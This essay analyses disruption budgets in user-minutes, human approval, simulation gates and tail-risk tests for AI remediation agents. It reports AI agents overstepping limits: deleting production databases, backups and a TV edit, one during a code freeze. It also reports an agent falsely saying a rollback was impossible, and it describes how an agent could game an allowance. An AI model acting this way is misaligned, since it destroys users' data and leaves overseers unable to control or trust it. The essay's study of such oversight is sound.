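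They also make the five-minute wait harder to justify. Suppose a bad repair for the 5% fault would cut off the other 950,000 users for 20 minutes, causing 19 million user-minutes of disruption. If the engineer caught every such mistake, the wait, which adds 250,000 user-minutes of disruption, would prevent more than it caused once more than 1.3% of the agent's proposals were this bad. If the engineer caught only 13.6% of them, the threshold would be 9.7%. At the tired testers' 5% rate, it would be 26%, and an operator shouldn't be using an agent that makes such harmful mistakes that often.

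### Making approval count

The obvious remedy is to ask people for approval less often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international research agenda, reports that Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity both regard approval fatigue as a central weakness. Microsoft argues that agents should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to people. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* proposes a gate based on the importance of the service, the agent's confidence in its diagnosis, and how busy the on-call engineers are. An operator using such a gate has to be careful that it doesn't let dangerous repairs through because the engineers are busy.

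People may also pay more attention to a whole plan than to each command in it. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Some of those rejections surely reflect users' preferences more than any danger, but a plan at least gives the reviewer something to judge. An engineer could approve one plan to drain a cell, restart its 20 servers and bring it back, instead of approving 22 commands one at a time.

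Operators can measure whether human approval works. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals. It also recommends planting test proposals that contain a material error, to see whether reviewers notice, and using software to block the test actions before they take effect. If reviewers approve everything without checking, an agent at L2 in Google's terms is effectively operating at L3, with more autonomy than the policy allows.

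### Limits in different units

Fixed limits can also be a poor match for the harm they are supposed to prevent. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* gives each agent separate budgets for tool calls, changes per period, spending and tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). Restarting one server counts as one change, the same as altering a setting for every server in the world. A decision budget has the same fault when it gives a typo the same weight as a global outage.

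Permissions by environment are just as coarse. They treat all production changes alike, so an engineer has to approve a restart whether it would interrupt 100 people for a minute or a million. The smaller restart loses 100 user-minutes. If the fault it would fix affects even 21 people, a five-minute wait for approval loses 105. Requests like this also help train reviewers to click "approve" out of habit.

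Google's division between minor and critical incidents is better, but someone still has to set the threshold, and teams that set it separately may permit very different amounts of harm. An operator could set it in user-minutes, for example by letting an agent act alone only if the largest plausible disruption is below 864,000. Deletions and leaks of private data would need separate rules, because an agent can destroy a customer's records without interrupting anyone's service.

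## Do equal user-minutes mean equal harm?

Under an allowance in user-minutes, any two disruptions with the same total count as equally bad. That is reasonable only if the operator can count the minutes correctly and each minute does about as much harm as any other.

### Counting each user's minutes

An operator can't see directly whether a service is working for a particular person. Hauer and colleagues developed user-uptime for Google's office software to infer this from the person's own requests. Google had also tried sending artificial test requests at regular intervals, but after years of effort these still did not fully represent what people do. For example, one Gmail outage affected only attachments, so a test that never opened an attachment would have missed it.

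User-uptime sorts the time between one request and the next into three kinds:

- Uptime, if the earlier request succeeded.
- Downtime, if the earlier request failed.
- Inactive time, if the gap is longer than a cutoff, which is 30 minutes for Gmail. The person has presumably stopped using the service, so this time counts as neither up nor down.

Google then adds up everybody's minutes:

user-uptime = total uptime / (total uptime + total downtime)

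Suppose somebody opens Gmail successfully at 9:00, gets errors at 9:10 and 9:12, succeeds at 9:20 and 9:25, and comes back at 11:00. The ten minutes from 9:10 to 9:20 are downtime. The ten minutes before and the five minutes after are uptime, and the time from 9:25 to 11:00 is inactive. This person's user-uptime is 15 / 25 = 60%.

Google set the cutoff at 30 minutes because 99% of the gaps between a Gmail user's requests are shorter than that. Using multiples of that cutoff did not significantly change the results.

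Hauer and colleagues tested user-uptime on simulated outages. They generated an hour of requests from 10,000 users, made every request fail for 15 minutes, and repeated this thousands of times. User-uptime and the share of successful requests were both close to the correct 75%, but user-uptime varied much less from run to run. When the simulated users retried after each failure, user-uptime stayed at 75% and the share of successful requests fell below it. For example, a user who normally sends one request a minute but retries every ten seconds during the outage would have 45 successes and 90 failures, a success rate of 33%.

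Heavy users can greatly distort a count of requests. In real traffic from one large group of Google users, 1% made 62% of the requests, and nearly everyone else made fewer than 100 each. If a fault had blocked only that 1%, 62% of requests would have failed, although the other 99% of users would have been unaffected.

Comparing the two measures can also reveal a bad repair. Google Drive had a fault that began on day 4 of a 30-day period. On either measure alone, it looked like a single problem lasting until day 26. But the two measures diverged on day 18, and engineers found that an attempted fix had introduced a second problem. An operator checking a remediation agent's work has the same reason to watch both measures.

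### What the count misses

The 30-minute cutoff can hide a long outage. If someone gets an error, gives up and tries again 45 minutes later, the gap counts as inactive. Suppose 1,000 people each check a service that is down every 45 minutes for four hours. They lose 240,000 user-minutes, but user-uptime records none. The undercount may matter little over a month, since longer cutoffs barely changed Google's figures. It matters more for a limit on one action, because people are most likely to give up during a long outage. An operator could correct for it by assuming the usual number of people for that hour wanted the service.

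Someone also has to decide what counts as a failure. Google took about a year to introduce user-uptime across its office software, and spent most of it deciding which operations to include and whether users could notice those operations failing. Google counts any failure a user might notice, even an unusually late notification of a new email. A minute of late notifications therefore counts the same as a minute without any email.

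Pinterest, the image-sharing site, adopted user-uptime because its success rate was a poor guide to what users experienced (Mukherji, 2021, *User Uptime in Practice*). The first version used only server records. Engineers then added failures on the user's side, such as app crashes and web pages that did not display, and found that these made up most of the downtime.

The fuller count also took longer to produce. A crashed app sends its log only after the user restarts it, and Pinterest's complete report was available a day late. According to Mukherji, engineers then had to correct it by hand before sharing it more widely, for example when another company's misconfigured equipment had caused an outage. Such a report comes too late to stop an agent in the middle of a repair. An operator could use server records for the automatic stop and update the ledger with the full count the next day.

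These problems make user-minutes approximate, but an operator can reduce most of them with better data. The assumption that all minutes are equally harmful is harder to fix.

### The same total, spread out or all at once

Hauer and colleagues compare a service that works badly for ten seconds at the start of every hour with one that works badly for six hours once a quarter. If the number of users stays constant, both services have the same total of bad user-minutes, because a 90-day quarter has 2,160 hours and 2,160 × 10 seconds is six hours. They consider the ten-second faults a minor nuisance, since people or their software can try again. During the six-hour fault, people lose nearly a full day's work.

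To tell such patterns apart, they calculate windowed user-uptime. For each length of window, from one minute up to the whole month or quarter, a program slides the window across the period and records the worst result:

score for window length w = lowest user-uptime in any window of length w

The score for a one-month window is the ordinary monthly figure. The one-day score is never better than the score for a window of several whole days, because availability over several days is an average, and at least one day must be no better than the average.

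In one month, Google Drive and Google's messaging service, Hangouts, both had an availability of 99.972%. (Google rescaled the published figures to keep the real ones secret.) The windowed scores showed that a single four-hour episode had lowered Hangouts' availability, while Drive had suffered many short faults. Hangouts would do better in a month without such an episode, but Drive would keep having these faults every month until somebody removed the cause.

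Two hypothetical services each have a million users who are always active, and each service loses 12 million user-minutes in 30 days. On one, 5% of users lose service once, for four hours. On the other, every user loses service for 24 seconds a day.

| Length of window | Worst availability: 5% of users, four hours, once | Worst availability: all users, 24 seconds a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 95% | 60% |
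| 4 hours | 95% | 99.83% |
| 1 day | 99.17% | 99.97% |
| 30 days | 99.97% | 99.97% |

The daily fault looks much worse than the four-hour fault when measured over a one-minute window, and much better when measured over a four-hour window. For office software, the four-hour fault is surely worse, because 50,000 people lose half a working day, while the daily fault only makes people reload a page. For telephone calls, the daily fault might be worse, because it would cut off everyone talking at the time.

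Hauer and colleagues rely on their own judgement of how much each pattern bothers users, and did not ask the users themselves. Researchers have asked electricity users similar questions.

### What a minute without power costs

*ICE Calculator 2* (Larsen, Carney and Eto, 2026) estimates what power interruptions cost American customers. It uses 4,156 valid survey responses from households and 5,287 from businesses and other organisations, including schools and hospitals. Households said whether they would pay a given price to avoid an interruption, while businesses and other organisations estimated what one would cost them. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which produced the estimates with a consulting firm, released them in February 2026 to replace a version from April 2025.

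| Length of interruption | Cost to a home | Per minute | Cost to a business | Per minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 5 minutes | $1.83 | $0.37 | $548 | $110 |
| 2 hours | $10.91 | $0.09 | $3,571 | $30 |
| 8 hours | $26.62 | $0.06 | $7,708 | $16 |
| 24 hours | $56.66 | $0.04 | $13,878 | $10 |

Longer interruptions cost more in total but less per minute. A 24-hour interruption is 12 times as long as a two-hour one, but it costs a home only about five times as much and a business about four times as much.

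This makes a large difference when the total is fixed. Each row below totals 144,000 customer-minutes, and the shortest interruption is five minutes.

| Interruption | Cost if all are homes | Cost if all are businesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 28,800 customers for 5 minutes | $53,000 | $15.8 million |
| 1,200 customers for 2 hours | $13,000 | $4.3 million |
| 100 customers for 24 hours | $5,700 | $1.4 million |

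The most expensive of these six interruptions costs almost 2,800 times as much as the cheapest. Counting people instead of accounts would narrow the gap between homes and businesses, since a factory may have hundreds of workers. But it would not explain why the five-minute interruption costs homes nine times as much as the 24-hour one.

The figures for the shortest interruptions are the least certain. They come from a statistical model, which gives an average cost of $548 for an interruption of up to five minutes, while the businesses' own answers averaged $1,001. Yet 48% of businesses expected such an interruption to cost them nothing. The general pattern does not depend on the model. Using the survey averages instead, two hours for 1,200 homes still cost 1.7 times as much as 24 hours for 100 homes.

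Many short power interruptions cost more than one long interruption with the same total duration. Google's engineers believe that for office software, the long interruption is worse. Both can be right, since a browser can repeat a failed request within seconds, while a factory may have to restart its machines. An operator therefore can't correct user-minutes with a general rule that long outages count extra, because the correction depends on what people are using the service for.

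The harm also depends on who the customers are and when the interruption happens. Larsen and colleagues found that power interruptions cost manufacturers, health-care providers and shops more than most other organisations, and cost schools less. Businesses lose less at night, at weekends, and when the power company warns them in advance. An agent that warned users ten minutes before a restart might reduce the harm without changing the number of user-minutes.

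Households that had lost power in the past year would pay $56.85 to avoid a 24-hour interruption, compared with $46.08 for those that had not. The households that had lost power may know better how much an interruption harms them, or they may have less patience for another one. If impatience is the reason, an agent's fifth restart of the month annoys people more than its first.

Willingness to pay is also an imperfect measure of harm, because it partly reflects what people can afford. Households with an income above $150,000 would pay 29% more to avoid a 24-hour interruption than those below $50,000. Having a household member with a health condition that a power cut could worsen, such as someone who needs supplemental oxygen, raises the amount by only 14%.

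The surveys covered interruptions of up to 24 hours and did not consider how many other customers lost power. Multiplying by the number of customers assumes that a blackout costs a household the same whether it affects one street or a whole state. Larsen and colleagues expect long, widespread blackouts to do much more harm to people who still have power. A failure of a large cloud service might similarly harm businesses that do not use it, if they depend on businesses that do.

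User-minutes are most reliable when an operator compares two ways of doing the same repair, for the same users at the same hour, because the differences between homes and factories, or noon and midnight, mostly cancel out. Those differences remain when a company applies a single limit to every service.

### A deleted database and 121 bad minutes

Some harm involves hardly any minutes. In his catalogue of example risks at Google, Brown includes an operator who accidentally deletes a database and has to restore it from a backup. It takes five minutes to notice and 480 minutes to restore, affects everybody, and happens once every 1,460 days, or about four years. The expected loss is:

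(5 + 480) × (365.25 / 1,460) × 100% = 121 bad minutes a year

That is just below the line of 131 bad minutes, above which a single risk is unacceptable with a 99.9% objective.

As with the failure of the hosting site, the yearly average doesn't show how large the event is. Each deletion causes all 485 bad minutes at once, more than 11 times the monthly budget, so a limit on single actions would catch it.

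The missing data are a separate problem that a limit on single actions would not catch. The calculation ends when the service is working again. If the newest backup was a day old, users have lost a day's work, but the score is the same as if the backup had been a minute old. The score can improve as the harm gets worse. Suppose the operator skipped the restoration and put an empty database online after ten minutes. The expected loss would fall from 121 bad minutes a year to about four, although users would have lost all their data.

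The result is also very sensitive to the estimates. If someone deleted the database once every 3.6 years instead of every four, the risk would exceed the threshold of 131. Brown recommends estimates that are likely to be within an order of magnitude of the true value, which is accurate enough to rank an overload above a faulty release but not to distinguish 121 from 131. An operator who gives agents permission to delete data also has to revise the four-year estimate, because an agent may perform far more operations than a person.

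Rare events can also get too little attention before anyone calculates a score. *Are your SLOs realistic* (Sachto, 2022) lists an accidentally deleted database among the incidents that Google's customers may want to consider, but it also advises teams not to spend too long discussing failures that happen less than once every couple of years. This advice is sensible for planning availability, but it would leave little time to discuss a deletion expected every four years.

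LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, criticizes risk budgets more broadly. It argues that they suit an insurer with a large portfolio of varied risks that can all be reduced to one or a few currencies. In an operations team, they can discourage people from mentioning a risk, because an unmentioned risk uses none of the budget.

### Three deletions

In July 2025, an AI coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. According to Fortune (2025), the data covered more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything.

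The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature could not restore the database and that every version was gone. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). The Stack, a technology news site, points out that Replit's documentation said a rollback would reverse database changes.

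Neither Fortune nor The Register mentions any customers losing service. The deletion may have caused no loss of user-minutes, in which case a budget that counted only interruptions would have given no reason to block it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said Replit would automatically keep development and production databases separate, improve rollbacks, and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not alter anything. None of these changes depends on how many people an action affects or for how long.

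A deletion can also cause a long outage. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a single command also removed the backups kept with the database, and that the outage lasted 30 hours. If the outage affected every customer, it amounted to 1,800 bad minutes, or more than three years of error budget under a 99.9% objective.

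The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that the agent was trying to fix a problem with login credentials and used an access token that nobody at PocketOS had realised could delete the data. The Verge advises some caution about the details because part of the account came from the chatbot. PocketOS eventually got its data back.

In October 2026, an agent with access to a production server reportedly deleted the finished edit of a season of the Swedish television programme *The Challenge*, weeks before its release. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* says that the backup system had also failed, so the editors had to cut the whole season again from the raw footage. TV4, the broadcaster, blamed "the human factor" instead of AI. The deletion destroyed months of work without interrupting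 anybody's service.

Of these three deletions, only the one at PocketOS caused a reported outage, and PocketOS recovered its data. The only deletion that caused a permanent loss would have counted as zero user-minutes.

### Weighting users and minutes

Supporters of user-minutes can answer some of these objections by changing the calculation. One option is to give critical users more weight:

weighted user-minutes = sum of (weight × users × minutes)

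Suppose 10,000 of the example service's million users are hospital staff, and the operator gives each of them a weight of 50. The operator has to recalculate the error budget with the same weights, which raises it from 43.2 million to 64.4 million weighted user-minutes. An allowance of 2% of the budget becomes 1.29 million. A restart that cuts off 60,000 ordinary users for ten minutes uses 600,000 weighted user-minutes and may go ahead. A restart that cuts off all the hospital staff for ten minutes uses 5 million, so the software blocks it. Without weights, the hospital restart would have used only 100,000 user-minutes and looked like the safer choice.

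The FCC's separate reporting rule for 911 failures has a similar purpose, and Mukherji describes Pinterest dividing its product by how critical each part is. The weights are hard to choose. The right weight for a shop changes between a quiet Tuesday and the week before Christmas, and the most persuasive customers may get the highest weights. But an operator does not need precise weights to improve on treating everyone's minutes as equal. A weight of 20 or 100 would also have stopped the hospital restart.

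The operator can also add a fixed number of minutes per person for each interruption, which would suit customers who lose most of their money in the first few minutes. Suppose the operator adds five. Restarting 100 servers one after another, with 10,000 people cut off for a minute each time, would then count as 6 million user-minutes instead of 1 million. The fault that affects 5% of users for 20 minutes would count as 1.25 million, also up from 1 million. The right number to add depends on the service, and it could be zero for software that retries without the user noticing.

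If long outages are the bigger worry, the operator can set limits over several time windows. With a limit of 864,000 user-minutes in any hour, the daily 24-second fault is acceptable because it uses only 400,000 each time. The four-hour fault uses 50,000 user-minutes every minute and exceeds the limit after about 17 minutes. Windowed user-uptime shows which lengths of outage are causing trouble, and so which windows need a limit.

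### Separate limits for lost data

Lost or leaked data are harder to measure in user-minutes. If 10,000 people each have to spend 30 minutes redoing their work, an operator could reasonably count that as 300,000 user-minutes. But no amount of extra work can recover the only copy of somebody's photographs or undo a leak of private data. An operator could stop an agent from deleting the photographs by counting the deletion as more user-minutes than the agent's budget allows, but that would amount to a ban.

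It is simpler to keep such actions out of the allowance. An operator can forbid agents to delete production data, require a person's approval, or set a separate budget for irreversible effects. These limits should not depend on the agent's judgment of what is reversible. Replit's agent mistook a reversible action for an irreversible one. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because an agent that wrongly believed it could restore a database might delete it.

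Before any deletion, software outside the agent could instead check that a recent backup exists somewhere the agent can't reach and that someone has restored data from it. At PocketOS, the recent backups were on the same storage volume as the database, so this check would have blocked the deletion unless there was another copy.

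## Can an action's disruption be predicted, and afterwards attributed?

Before an operator can count an action against an allowance, software has to estimate how many people the action will affect and for how long. Most forecasting tools estimate only how many people or services an action will affect, not for how long. After the action, the operator has to work out how much of the disruption it caused, which is difficult if the service was already failing.

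### How GuardedAct rates a repair

*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes GuardedAct, a program that tests an AI model's proposed repairs on a simulated copy of a service. It is designed for services made up of many small programs that call one another. The model receives a diagnosis, recent measurements and a map of which programs depend on which, then ranks possible repairs of five types: restarting a program, draining it, shifting traffic, limiting the rate of requests, and rolling back a configuration.

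The copy consists of simple stand-ins for the real programs. They replay the last five minutes of traffic, and GuardedAct applies the repair and follows its effects for 60 simulated seconds. It then calculates:

blast radius = sum over dependent services of (traffic weight × probability of degradation)

The sum covers services within three steps of the repair's target on the map. In a pilot study, effects further away made up less than 2% of the total. The traffic weight is a service's request rate, scaled to between 0 and 1. The "probability" is the fraction of the simulated minute that a service spends degraded. A service counts as degraded if its slowest 1% of requests take over 50% longer than before, or if its error rate rises by more than five percentage points.

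Suppose a repair degrades a news feed (weight 1) for 15 seconds and a messaging service (weight 0.5) for 30 seconds. With durations in minutes, the blast radius is 1 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5.

GuardedAct next calculates how safely it could reverse the repair:

rollback confidence = 1 − (blast radius / largest blast radius among the candidates) × (1 − reversibility)

Reversibility ranges from 0.10 for a restart to 0.90 for a configuration rollback, based on 30 past recoveries that people had labelled. By default, GuardedAct runs a repair automatically if its rollback confidence is at least 0.6 and otherwise sends it to a person.

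This formula compares the candidates only with one another, so it does not set the absolute limit on total damage that an allowance needs. A configuration rollback always scores at least 0.90 and runs without approval, however many users it might affect. If a restart is the only candidate, it scores 0.10 and needs approval, even if hardly anybody would notice it. The same restart would run automatically if the list also included a repair with a blast radius at least 2.25 times as large.

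### GuardedAct on a test network

Cai and colleagues tested GuardedAct on a small social network built for research. They introduced five faults, including a memory leak and an invalid setting, and repeated each one 100 times. They compared GuardedAct with a model that acted directly, a fixed runbook that matched each fault to a repair, and a model that was restricted to the five repair types but had no simulation.

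| Result | Model acts directly | Fixed runbook | Five repair types only | GuardedAct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Service recovered within five minutes | 64% | 66% | 78% | 87.4% |
| Unaffected services degraded after the repair | 25.6% | 19.8% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| Rollbacks that succeeded | 55% | 62% | 70% | 90% |
| Average time to recovery | 59.6 s | 60.0 s | 52.6 s | 61.4 s |
| Actions sent to a person | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35% |

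GuardedAct did the least damage, but more than half of its advantage over the unrestricted model came simply from limiting the choice of repairs. The simulation took 8.2 seconds on average. During a total outage of the example service with one million users, that delay would add about 137,000 user-minutes of downtime, which is worth accepting if it prevents a bad repair.

The recovery times probably leave out a realistic wait for approval. If each trial involved one action and an engineer needed five minutes to approve it, sending 35% of actions to a person would add 105 seconds to the average. When Cai and colleagues required more caution by raising the confidence threshold from 0.3 to 0.9, the harm rate fell from 12% to below 2%, but recovery also fell from 94% to 65%, and people had to review 80% of the actions.

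These results are good evidence that trying a repair on a copy prevents some harm, at least on one small application. They don't show that the forecasts are accurate, because Cai and colleagues did not compare each predicted blast radius with the damage that followed.

### From a blast radius to user-minutes

GuardedAct's blast radius mostly measures reach. It includes time only as a fraction of one simulated minute, so it misses anything that happens after that minute. If a repair breaks the news feed 45 seconds into the simulation, the feed contributes 0.25 to the blast radius whether it recovers 15 seconds or six hours later. If 800,000 people use the feed, the short failure loses 200,000 user-minutes and the long one loses 288 million.

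To get user-minutes, the operator has to replace traffic weights with people and fractions with minutes:

user-minutes = sum over groups of users of (people in the group × minutes until their service works again)

Adding up groups of users instead of services avoids double-counting someone who has both the feed and the messaging service open. The operator also needs a stricter definition of failure, because many people would not notice a page that takes 50% longer to load.

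The number of people an action will disrupt is usually easier to predict than the number of minutes the disruption will last. An operator knows roughly how many users each server handles, and can restrict a tool to one server. The number of minutes depends on what goes wrong, how soon somebody notices and whether the first attempt to reverse it works.

### Why duration is hard to forecast

The time taken to notice a fault can account for most of the total, as it did for the faulty release in Brown's catalogue that nobody noticed for a day. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that engineers resolve incidents faster when an automatic monitor reports them than when a person does, partly because the monitor's alert often links to instructions. Low-severity incidents lasted longest, because engineers often left them unresolved. A mistake that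 affects 500 people for a day causes 720,000 user-minutes of disruption, while one that affects 50,000 people for ten minutes causes 500,000.

A forecast also has to allow for rollbacks that fail. Suppose reversing a bad change takes two minutes, but one attempt in ten fails, as in GuardedAct's tests, and an engineer then needs another hour. The average recovery takes 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 62 = 8 minutes, four times as long as a successful rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories between tasks, identifies rollback as the least developed capability. Restoring an agent's own records, for example, does not restore a database the agent deleted.

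Past incidents are a poor guide to how long the next one will last. *MTTR* (2024), a post on the reliability blog Surfing Complexity, argues that outage lengths follow a power law, a distribution in which a few very long outages account for most of the total outage time. The average length of past outages then depends heavily on whether the record includes one of the longest. *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a Google report by Davidovič, uses simulations to show that average recovery times are poorly suited to making decisions or spotting trends.

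Incident records do not always make clear how long a fault lasted. Surfing Complexity's *Fun with incident data and statistical process control* (2025) analysed 591 incidents from 2025. One report gave a period of almost 17 hours, but it was unclear whether the fault lasted that long or engineers had only detected it during that time.

Forecasts of yearly totals can be much more accurate. In *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025), a simple statistical model estimated the yearly number of outages from one type of cause to within 6%. Such an estimate helps an operator plan for the year but doesn't predict whether the next restart will go wrong.

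### Predictions compared with what broke

The best recent test of predicted against actual damage concerns changes to code. In *Software World Models*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) changed software systems, ran the parts that depended on the changed code, and compared what broke with predictions made beforehand. They scored each prediction from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the predicted failures exactly matched the actual ones.

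Predicting that a change will affect everything connected to it on the dependency map scored 0.431 on synthetic systems, while a language model trained on the results of earlier changes scored 0.571. The map was better at predicting failures through the dependencies it contained, but the model found more of the failures through connections missing from the map. On real software libraries, though, the model scored only 0.198 for those missing connections, compared with 0.137 for the map. GuardedAct has the same weakness as the map method because it relies on its own map being complete.

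Su and colleagues also trained a coding agent on these results. On the real libraries, it listed about half of the affected components before acting, up from 28% without the training. In some of their tests, running a lightweight check on every dependent component worked better than relying on predictions. An operator who can run such checks on a copy of the service may not need a sophisticated prediction.

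Predicting the size of an effect seems harder than predicting its direction. *CivWorldBench* (2026) tested how well language models could forecast the effects of interventions in simulated worlds. Most predicted the direction better than chance, but nearly all were so far off on the size that assuming no effect would have been more accurate. Those worlds are very different from a data centre, but a disruption allowance also depends on estimating the size of an effect.

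The order-of-magnitude estimates that Brown recommends could be wrong by a factor of ten for a single action. An action estimated to cause 100,000 user-minutes of disruption might really cause 1 million, more than the example allowance of 864,000. To allow for errors of that size, the operator could approve only actions with estimates up to 86,400, a tenth of the allowance. At 10,000 user-minutes per server, the operator could then approve restarting eight of the 100 servers as one action, but not nine.

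The operator can reduce this margin by saving every forecast and comparing it with the measured result. If restarts usually cause twice the disruption forecast, the software can double the amount it counts against the budget for each restart. Google's requirement that agents' tools support a dry run would make these records easier to collect. The operator could use them to correct common errors long before they contained enough examples to correct rare ones.

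### When the average hides a disaster

Rare failures are a problem even for software that forecasts the average perfectly. Suppose an agent wants to switch the example service to a standby database. There is a 99% chance that this costs 100,000 user-minutes, and a 1% chance that it takes the whole service down for an hour, which costs 60 million. The expected cost is:

0.99 × 100,000 + 0.01 × 60,000,000 = 699,000

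The action's expected disruption is below the allowance of 864,000 user-minutes, so software that checks the expected value lets the agent go ahead. If the bad outcome occurs, that one action uses 139% of the month's error budget.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, found a similar gap in AI systems that learn to navigate among simulated hazards. On one task, a standard training method had an average cost of 19, within the budget of 25, but its worst 10% of runs averaged 139. Tetteh and Fleming recommend checking the average for the worst runs, known as conditional value at risk, as well as the overall average.

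The table applies several possible tests to the database switch. The last column reduces the chance of the hour-long outage to one in 1,000.

| Figure the software compares with 864,000 | 1% chance of 60 million | 0.1% chance of 60 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected cost | 699,000: allowed | 159,900: allowed |
| 95th percentile | 100,000: allowed | 100,000: allowed |
| 99th percentile | 100,000: allowed | 100,000: allowed |
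| Average of the worst 10% | 6.09 million: refused | 699,000: allowed |
| Worst credible case | 60 million: refused | 60 million: refused |

A percentile ignores everything beyond it, so the 99th percentile would still be 100,000 if the bad outcome lasted a week. The average of the worst 10% takes the size of the disaster into account, but an action can still pass if the disaster is rare enough.

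Only the worst-case test rules out both versions. Its weakness is that the word "credible" is vague. Almost any restart could conceivably bring down a whole service, and an agent that had to allow for every such possibility could hardly repair anything. The test is most useful when the operator can show that the possible damage is firmly limited, for example because the agent's tool can reach only one group of machines.

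*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) combines a test of this kind with a shared budget. Before each step, its software samples possible outcomes, gives the worst ones more weight, and checks whether the result fits within the remaining budget. With one Llama model, this reduced the success rate of one class of attacks on the agent from 45.5% to about 14%. The experiments involved attackers rather than outages.

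Sampling can also miss rare failures. If an outcome has a 1% chance, 20 simulations miss it 82% of the time, and 300 miss it 5% of the time. At GuardedAct's 8.2 seconds per simulation, running 300 in a row would take 41 minutes, though an operator could run many at once. Adding simulations would never reveal a failure that occurs through a dependency they leave out.

### Limiting the damage without knowing the odds

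Automatic stops avoid some of these problems because they work even if nobody knows how likely a failure is. Suppose a monitor detects that the database switch has gone wrong and restores service within two minutes. A failure then causes 2 million lost user-minutes instead of 60 million, and the expected loss falls to 119,000, but a failure would still use more than twice the allowance.

The operator could also limit the reach by trying the switch on 10% of users first, which is much safer than relying on the stop alone. A two-minute failure would then use 200,000 user-minutes, well within the allowance. If the stop failed and the outage lasted an hour, it would use 6 million, or 14% of the monthly budget instead of 139%.

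Some repairs don't allow this. A database may have to switch over for everybody at once, and a deletion can't be switched off afterwards. Tetteh and Fleming found a comparable problem in their simulations. On some tasks, they could bring the worst runs within budget while the system still did its job, but on the crowded navigation tasks, stricter limits made the system nearly useless before its worst runs became safe. When a repair has no safe form, the operator has to decide whether to accept the risk, and an allowance based on average harm would hide that decision.

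### What would have happened anyway

The effect of an agent's repair is the difference between the user-minutes the service lost and those it would have lost if the agent had done nothing. After the action, the monitoring system can measure only the actual loss.

Suppose a fault has cut off 50,000 people. Ten minutes later, an agent starts a repair that interrupts another 30,000. Five minutes after that, everybody has service again. During the repair, users lose 80,000 × 5 = 400,000 user-minutes. Whether the repair reduced the total loss depends on when the fault would otherwise have ended.

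| End of the fault without the repair | User-minutes lost after minute 10 | Effect of the repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minute 12 | 100,000 | Adds 300,000 |
| Minute 18 | 400,000 | None |
| Minute 40 | 1.5 million | Saves 1.1 million |

The operator has to estimate the middle column, and past averages are a poor basis for that. A staged repair can provide better evidence. If 20 servers have the same fault, the agent can restart ten and leave the others for two minutes. If only the restarted servers recover, the restart probably fixed them. This comparison makes users of the other ten servers wait two minutes longer for a repair, and it doesn't work for a single database.

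The harm to the 30,000 people who had working service until the repair began is easier to measure, because records of individual users' requests would show a new interruption of 150,000 user-minutes. A ledger could attribute at least that amount to the agent without guessing how long the original fault would have lasted. But counting only new interruptions would miss a failed repair that merely prolongs the outage. If the agent's attempt delayed an engineer's fix by 20 minutes, the original 50,000 people would lose another 1 million user-minutes, though no new users would be affected.

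If the user-minutes an agent saves were added to its allowance, it could use a good repair to offset the harm from a reckless one. The agent in the last row, for example, could cause another 1.1 million user-minutes of disruption. An agent could also increase its allowance by repairing an outage it had caused, and the increase would be larger if the estimate of how long the outage would have lasted were more pessimistic. An operator can avoid this by keeping estimated savings in a separate record of the agent's performance and using them to help decide which repairs are worth attempting, but not to increase the allowance.

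### Thirteen hours without Cost Explorer

People may disagree about the cause of an outage even when they know how long it lasted. In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending on Amazon's cloud, failed in one region of mainland China for about 13 hours, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442*.

Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarises a Financial Times investigation that cited four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes, and it reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

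Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" rather than AI, and called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. It said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers had contacted it about the problem. According to Engadget, Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the employee involved had broader permissions than expected. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never published it.

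These accounts are compatible. Kiro may have made a bad decision, and the permissions may have let it carry that decision out. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the same environment, but this doesn't explain why Kiro deleted it.

The operator could have recorded the full disruption against the deletion in a ledger without settling who was to blame. If everyone in the region lost the service for the full 13 hours, the region had 780 bad minutes, 18 times the monthly budget under a 99.9% objective. If Cost Explorer's users were spread evenly over all 39 regions, there were only 20 bad minutes worldwide, or 46% of the budget. The operator has to choose between these calculations before an incident, or people will argue about which one to use as well as who was to blame.

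The total in user-minutes is unknown because Amazon has not published how many people were affected. If an average of 500 people were trying to use the tool, they lost 390,000 user-minutes. That is less than half the allowance in the earlier example, so the limit would not have stopped the deletion even with a perfect forecast. If the software had instead expected the rebuild to take ten minutes, its estimate of the duration would have been too low by a factor of 78.

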